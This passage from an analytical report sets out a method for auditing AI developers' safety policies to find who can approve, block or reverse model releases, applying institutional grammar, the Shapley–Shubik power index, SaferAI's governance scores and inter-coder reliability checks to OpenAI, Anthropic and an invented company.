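| Reversal | Who can undo the decision, and would that still help? | Weights that other people have already copied |
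| Appointment and dismissal | Who chooses the actor, and who can remove them? | Advisers chosen by the person they advise |
| Amendment | Who can change this rule, and how quickly? | Changes that take effect on the day of publication |
| Remedy for breach | What happens if somebody ignores the rule, and who can enforce it? | A promise with no penalty |

The auditor should rewrite every passive sentence in the policy with a person as its subject, leaving the subject blank if the policy doesn't name one. Marking each answer as stated, inferred or not found also helps. A blank can be one of the most useful results, as with the question of who can dismiss Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

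It's easy to misjudge what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond, because people tend to assume that inaction blocks a release. A simple check is to imagine that the reviewer falls ill the day before a release and nobody takes over. If the release would go ahead anyway, the reviewer doesn't hold an approval right, whatever verb the policy uses for the reviewer's role.

The same questions also apply to laws. For example, they include what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the proposed MONITOR Act, a developer that needs a licence can't proceed until it is granted, whereas a model subject to the European Commission's recall power can stay on the market unless the Commission acts.

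The auditor should also save a dated copy of every document. Zhu found nine cases in which companies had changed a file without giving it a new address or version label.

### What the method borrows from the grammar of institutions

Political scientists have a well-developed method for analyzing rules. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed sorting the statements that make up an institution into rules, norms and shared strategies. *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, 2010) turned this scheme into coding steps and tried them on a US transportation law and a Georgia abortion law.

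A statement can have up to five parts. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, has a policy that the chief executive must not release a model unless the safety committee has approved it, or else the board will dismiss her.

| Part | In Halden's policy |
|---|---|
| Attribute: whom the statement applies to | The chief executive |
| Deontic: must, may or must not | Must not |
| Aim: the action | Release a model |
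| Condition: when, where, if or unless | Unless the safety committee has approved it |
| Or else: the penalty | The board will dismiss her |

The statement is a rule because it has all five parts. Without the threat of dismissal, it would be a norm. If it also lacked "must not", it would be a shared strategy, which only describes what people do.

This grammar needs some changes before it can show who holds approval. In Halden's rule, the safety committee can stop a release, but it appears only in the condition because the rule is addressed to the chief executive. An auditor who looked only at the attribute would find the chief executive and miss the committee. The audit therefore includes a separate question about whose agreement the decision requires.

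Basurto and colleagues also discarded definitions because they didn't count them as institutional statements. Doing so with a safety framework would omit some of its most important text. The definition of "highly capable" helps determine when Anthropic needs an outside review, and "OpenAI Leadership" is identified as the chief executive or a delegate only in a definition. The researchers also treated "should" and "must" as equally strong. An audit of approval rights needs to distinguish them, since a committee that "should" approve a model may have no way to stop it.

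The penalty for breaching a policy often comes from another document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" after a breach, but OpenAI itself decides what that is. California's Senate Bill 53 adds a fine for breaches of the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Similar sentences in the two frameworks can therefore have very different consequences.

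Four of the audit's ten questions have no obvious place in the five-part grammar: what evidence the actor sees, who appoints the actor, who can reverse the decision and who can amend the rule. Ostrom (2005) addresses some of these questions with a separate classification of rules. For example, boundary rules determine who enters and leaves a position, information rules cover who knows what, and aggregation rules determine how several people's choices become one decision. She also considers the default when no rule exists, which is common in AI policies.

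An auditor can sometimes identify the approver even when the verb is passive. In the transportation law, a planning organisation "shall be designated" for each large urban area, and the next lines describe how. One route is an agreement between the state's governor and local governments that represent at least 75% of the affected people. The governor can therefore block that route, and so can any group of local governments that represents more than 25% of those people. The approver is harder to identify from OpenAI's wording.

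### A worked sentence from OpenAI

In section 2.5 of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". OpenAI adds in the same sentence that it may deploy the model.

The aim is to approve a model, and the condition is that its remaining risk is acceptable. The attribute is missing because OpenAI doesn't name anyone who approves. The word "may" is also a problem, because it permits approval without requiring it before work continues. Just before this sentence, OpenAI rules out deploying a model whose risk is too high until it has added sufficient safeguards, but it doesn't mention continued development there. On the wording of this section alone, a team could keep developing a model that nobody had approved.

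The next step is to look for an approver elsewhere in the document. In section 6, OpenAI makes one of its companies responsible for complying with the California law and its Irish subsidiary for complying with the EU code. Neither statement identifies a person who approves a model. OpenAI then refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on "deployment governance".

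Appendix B gives "all final decisions" to the chief executive or a designee, specifically including whether to accept residual risks and whether to deploy. So the best answer is that the chief executive or a designee approves the model.

This inference is strong for a public release. It's a little weaker for continued development, because the cross-reference mentions only deployment. It's weaker still for some kinds of risk. The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If manipulation were a model's main danger, the chief executive would presumably still decide, but the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have no clear duty under Appendix B to assess that danger first.

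The completed audit of the sentence looks like this:

| Record | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The chief executive or a delegate | Inferred from Appendix B |
| Verb | Approve, but with no ban on continuing without approval | Stated |
| Trigger and its judge | A covered model has acceptable remaining risk; the chief executive or a delegate accepts the risk | Trigger stated; judge inferred from Appendix B |
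| Evidence seen | Test results, and advice from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate" | Partly inferred |
| Timing | Tests come before deployment; no timetable for approving development | Stated for deployment; otherwise not found |
| Default on silence | Development probably continues | Inferred |
| Reversal | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | Stated in Appendix B and the California agreement |
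| Appointment and dismissal | The board can remove the chief executive, who chooses any delegate | Company law and Appendix B |
| Amendment | OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer framework; leadership decides on changes to Appendix B | Stated, though nobody has a named right to approve changes to the newer framework |
| Remedy for breach | A fine of up to $1 million under California law | Stated in the law, but hard to apply to this sentence |

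The last two rows show that OpenAI could choose a different approver by rewriting Appendix B, without changing the framework it must follow under California law. If somebody released a model without the chief executive's agreement, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't breached the framework, because the framework only refers readers to Appendix B for more detail. California could reply that this cross-reference makes Appendix B part of the framework. OpenAI could settle the question by replacing "may be approved" with a sentence that names the approver and requires the work to wait for approval.

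### Measuring how often a vote is decisive

Once an auditor knows whose agreement a decision needs, they can measure how formal power is divided among those parties with an index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. The auditor lists every order in which the parties could agree to a proposal one at a time. In each order, one party's agreement turns a proposal that would fail into one that passes. A party's score is the share of orders in which its agreement does this.

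Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, the chief executive and the RSO must both approve a Risk Report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) learns of the decision afterwards. These three can be ordered in six ways. In each order, the proposal passes when the second of the two officers agrees, regardless of where the trust comes. The chief executive is the second officer to agree in three orders and the RSO in the other three, so each scores 1/2 and the trust scores 0.

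If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must also agree, which makes four parties. They can be arranged in 24 orders, and the last party to agree is always decisive. Each party comes last in six orders, so each scores 6/24, or 1/4. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides after receiving the SAG's advice, so the chief executive scores 1 and the SAG scores 0.

These scores treat a board as one person, which can be misleading. Suppose Halden's chief executive needs at least three of the safety committee's four members to agree to a release. If the committee counts as one party, it and the chief executive each score 1/2. If each member counts separately, the chief executive is decisive only when she comes fourth or fifth in the line of five, so she scores 2/5. The members split the other 3/5 equally, for 3/20 each. An auditor should therefore state whether a score belongs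 to a body or to its members.

#### What the index misses

The index measures how the parties share power, not how hard it is to get something approved, so it can give the same scores to opposite rules. Anthropic needs all four parties to approve a report that depends heavily on marginal risk, but any one of them can declare a report significantly redacted. Under the second rule the first party to say yes is always decisive, so each party scores 1/4, the same as under the first rule. Yet if each party independently said yes 90% of the time, the first rule would produce a yes 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the second would produce one almost always.

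It also doesn't account for how often a rule applies. If one report in ten went to the trust for approval, the trust's average score over all ten would be 1/40. Whoever decides which reports depend on marginal risk can lower that average further.

The scores also leave out the power to appoint people. The RSO scores 1/2 even if the chief executive could replace that officer before the next vote, which would put the chief executive's real share much closer to 1. The trust's score of 0 on ordinary reports similarly understates its influence, because the trust elects most of the directors who supervise the chief executive.

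The index also doesn't measure information, so it captures what Aghion and Tirole called formal authority but misses real authority. An advisory group scores 0 even if the chief executive can't judge the tests herself and has therefore followed its advice on every release.

A power to reverse a decision is the hardest to score, because its strength depends on how often the holder learns enough to use it, and the policy's text doesn't show that. If the board can always undo a release in time, it has something close to a veto, and it and the chief executive might score 0.5 each. But the power lapses if the board says nothing. Suppose the directors learn enough to act on only three releases out of ten. The chief executive would then share power in three cases and hold all of it in seven, averaging 0.85 (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1), and the board would average 0.15.

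The index is still useful for checking claims about a body's importance. If a company describes a committee as central to its safety decisions and the committee scores 0, the company should be able to explain how the committee influences those decisions.

### What SaferAI's scores measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, has done the most detailed comparison of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Scores range from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and vague promises score lower than firm ones.

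Governance made up a quarter of the total. Its criteria covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency. The table gives the overall and governance scores, followed by three criteria that bear directly on approval:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Protocol for go/no-go decisions | Committee advising management | Board committee on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
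| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
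| Naver | 10% | 18% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, the highest such figure for any part of the study. Banking and nuclear power have long used boards, risk officers and auditors, so AI companies could improve their governance without inventing new practices. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance.

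A named committee can score highly without the power to block a decision. OpenAI's SAG earned 90% as an advisory committee because the criterion is having a body with expertise that meets regularly and advises management. It scores 0 on the Shapley–Shubik index. Stelling and colleagues partly accounted for this with a separate criterion for people who can challenge management, on which OpenAI scored 50%.

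Naver and OpenAI both scored 90% for board committees, despite an even bigger difference between their policies. Naver's framework gives "final decisions" to its board or risk management committee, while OpenAI's lets the chief executive decide and the board step in afterwards. An auditor would record that Naver's directors have a power of approval and OpenAI's have a power of reversal. If the directors did nothing, Naver would have no approval, while the decision of OpenAI's chief executive would stand.

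Six companies scored 75% for their go/no-go protocols in SaferAI's study, yet the study also found it unclear in most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto. Both can be true because a company can describe the steps and standards for a decision in detail without making clear who can refuse. SaferAI set out to assess whether companies had described good risk management, and it warned that it measured the presence of commitments, not their quality.

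The scores are also getting old, so the study is now more useful for its criteria than for its ranking. SaferAI revised the study's text after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but still scores version 2.2, from May 2025. Zhu's collection shows that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have also published new versions of their policies in 2026.

### Checking the audit with a second coder

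Two careful people can read the same clause differently, so at least two should complete the audit separately before they compare answers. SaferAI had one researcher score the governance criteria, and then two others reviewed the scores. Such a review catches mistakes, but reviewers who have seen a score may be inclined to accept it. The team kept revising until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how often independent readers would have disagreed at the start.

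The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the coders agree, but it can overstate their reliability because some answers match by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 50 clauses and each marks 10 as approval rights. They agree on 44 clauses, or 88%. Because approval rights are rare, the coders would have agreed on about 68% even if each had chosen 10 clauses at random (0.2² + 0.8²). Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63, just below the 0.667 minimum for the closely related measure that Zhu used.

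The coders should also be different enough to make different mistakes. Zhu's repeat runs with a single AI model agreed with one another at 0.86 on whether companies had announced a change, but at only about 0.7 with the codes Zhu had checked. Two lawyers from the same firm might also share a misreading. A lawyer and an engineer would probably make a better pair, since the lawyer would notice what "approve" means and the engineer which stages of training the policy skips.

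Coders can reduce disagreement by splitting a broad question into yes-or-no questions. For example, they can replace "How strong is the committee?", which is open to argument, with narrower questions such as "Must the release wait for the committee's vote?", which usually has an answer. If the coders still disagree after rereading the text, they should publish both answers instead of averaging them. When two trained readers can't agree on who approves a release, the policy is ambiguous, and the company's own staff might face the same ambiguity when they have to decide on one.

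### Records that would show what happens in practice

Auditing a policy's text can't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. A company can also be stricter in practice than its policy requires, as Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI suggests.

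Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure companies' practices from their public disclosures. They divided eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

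A zero meant only that the researchers hadn't found enough evidence. A company might protect its weights very well and have good reasons not to publish the details. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. For approval rights, the most useful evidence would be:

- **Dated approvals** that identify the exact version of the model, the permitted uses and the person who signed.
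- **Delivery times** for each report, so that an auditor can see how long the board or trust had to read it.
- **Advice next to decisions**, including every case in which leadership rejected or didn't wait for its advisers' recommendation.
- **Minutes and votes**, with dissents, requests for more evidence and delays.
- **Decisions about scope**, especially models that somebody ruled too minor for review.
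- **Delegations, appointments and dismissals**, with dates that an auditor can compare with disputed releases.
- **Interpretations of the policy**, including the ones that nobody published.
- **Halts and restarts**, with the name of whoever ordered each one and whoever allowed the work to resume.
- **Staff complaints**, with the date of each complaint and of any release that followed.

An auditor would also need the contracts and board resolutions that grant powers outside the framework, such as the unpublished resolution that gives OpenAI's safety committee its authority.

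A committee that has approved fifty models and refused none may approve whatever it receives, or staff may withdraw weak proposals before the committee sees them. Drafts and requests for changes would help an auditor tell which. A single refusal that cost the company money would be stronger evidence of real authority than a long run of easy approvals.

The public doesn't need to see all of these records, since some would help attackers or expose staff. An outside reviewer could inspect them and publish the results. Anthropic already promises that roughly once a year it will commission a review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That reviewer could check whether both officers approved a report before the company acted on it, but not whether they were right to approve it, because the review covers only procedure.

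Software could provide better evidence of approval than a signature. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and for comprehensive records of those changes. A company could similarly build its release system to block a model's release until every required approver had approved it in the system. The system's log would then show who approved each release and when, and whether anyone had bypassed the block.
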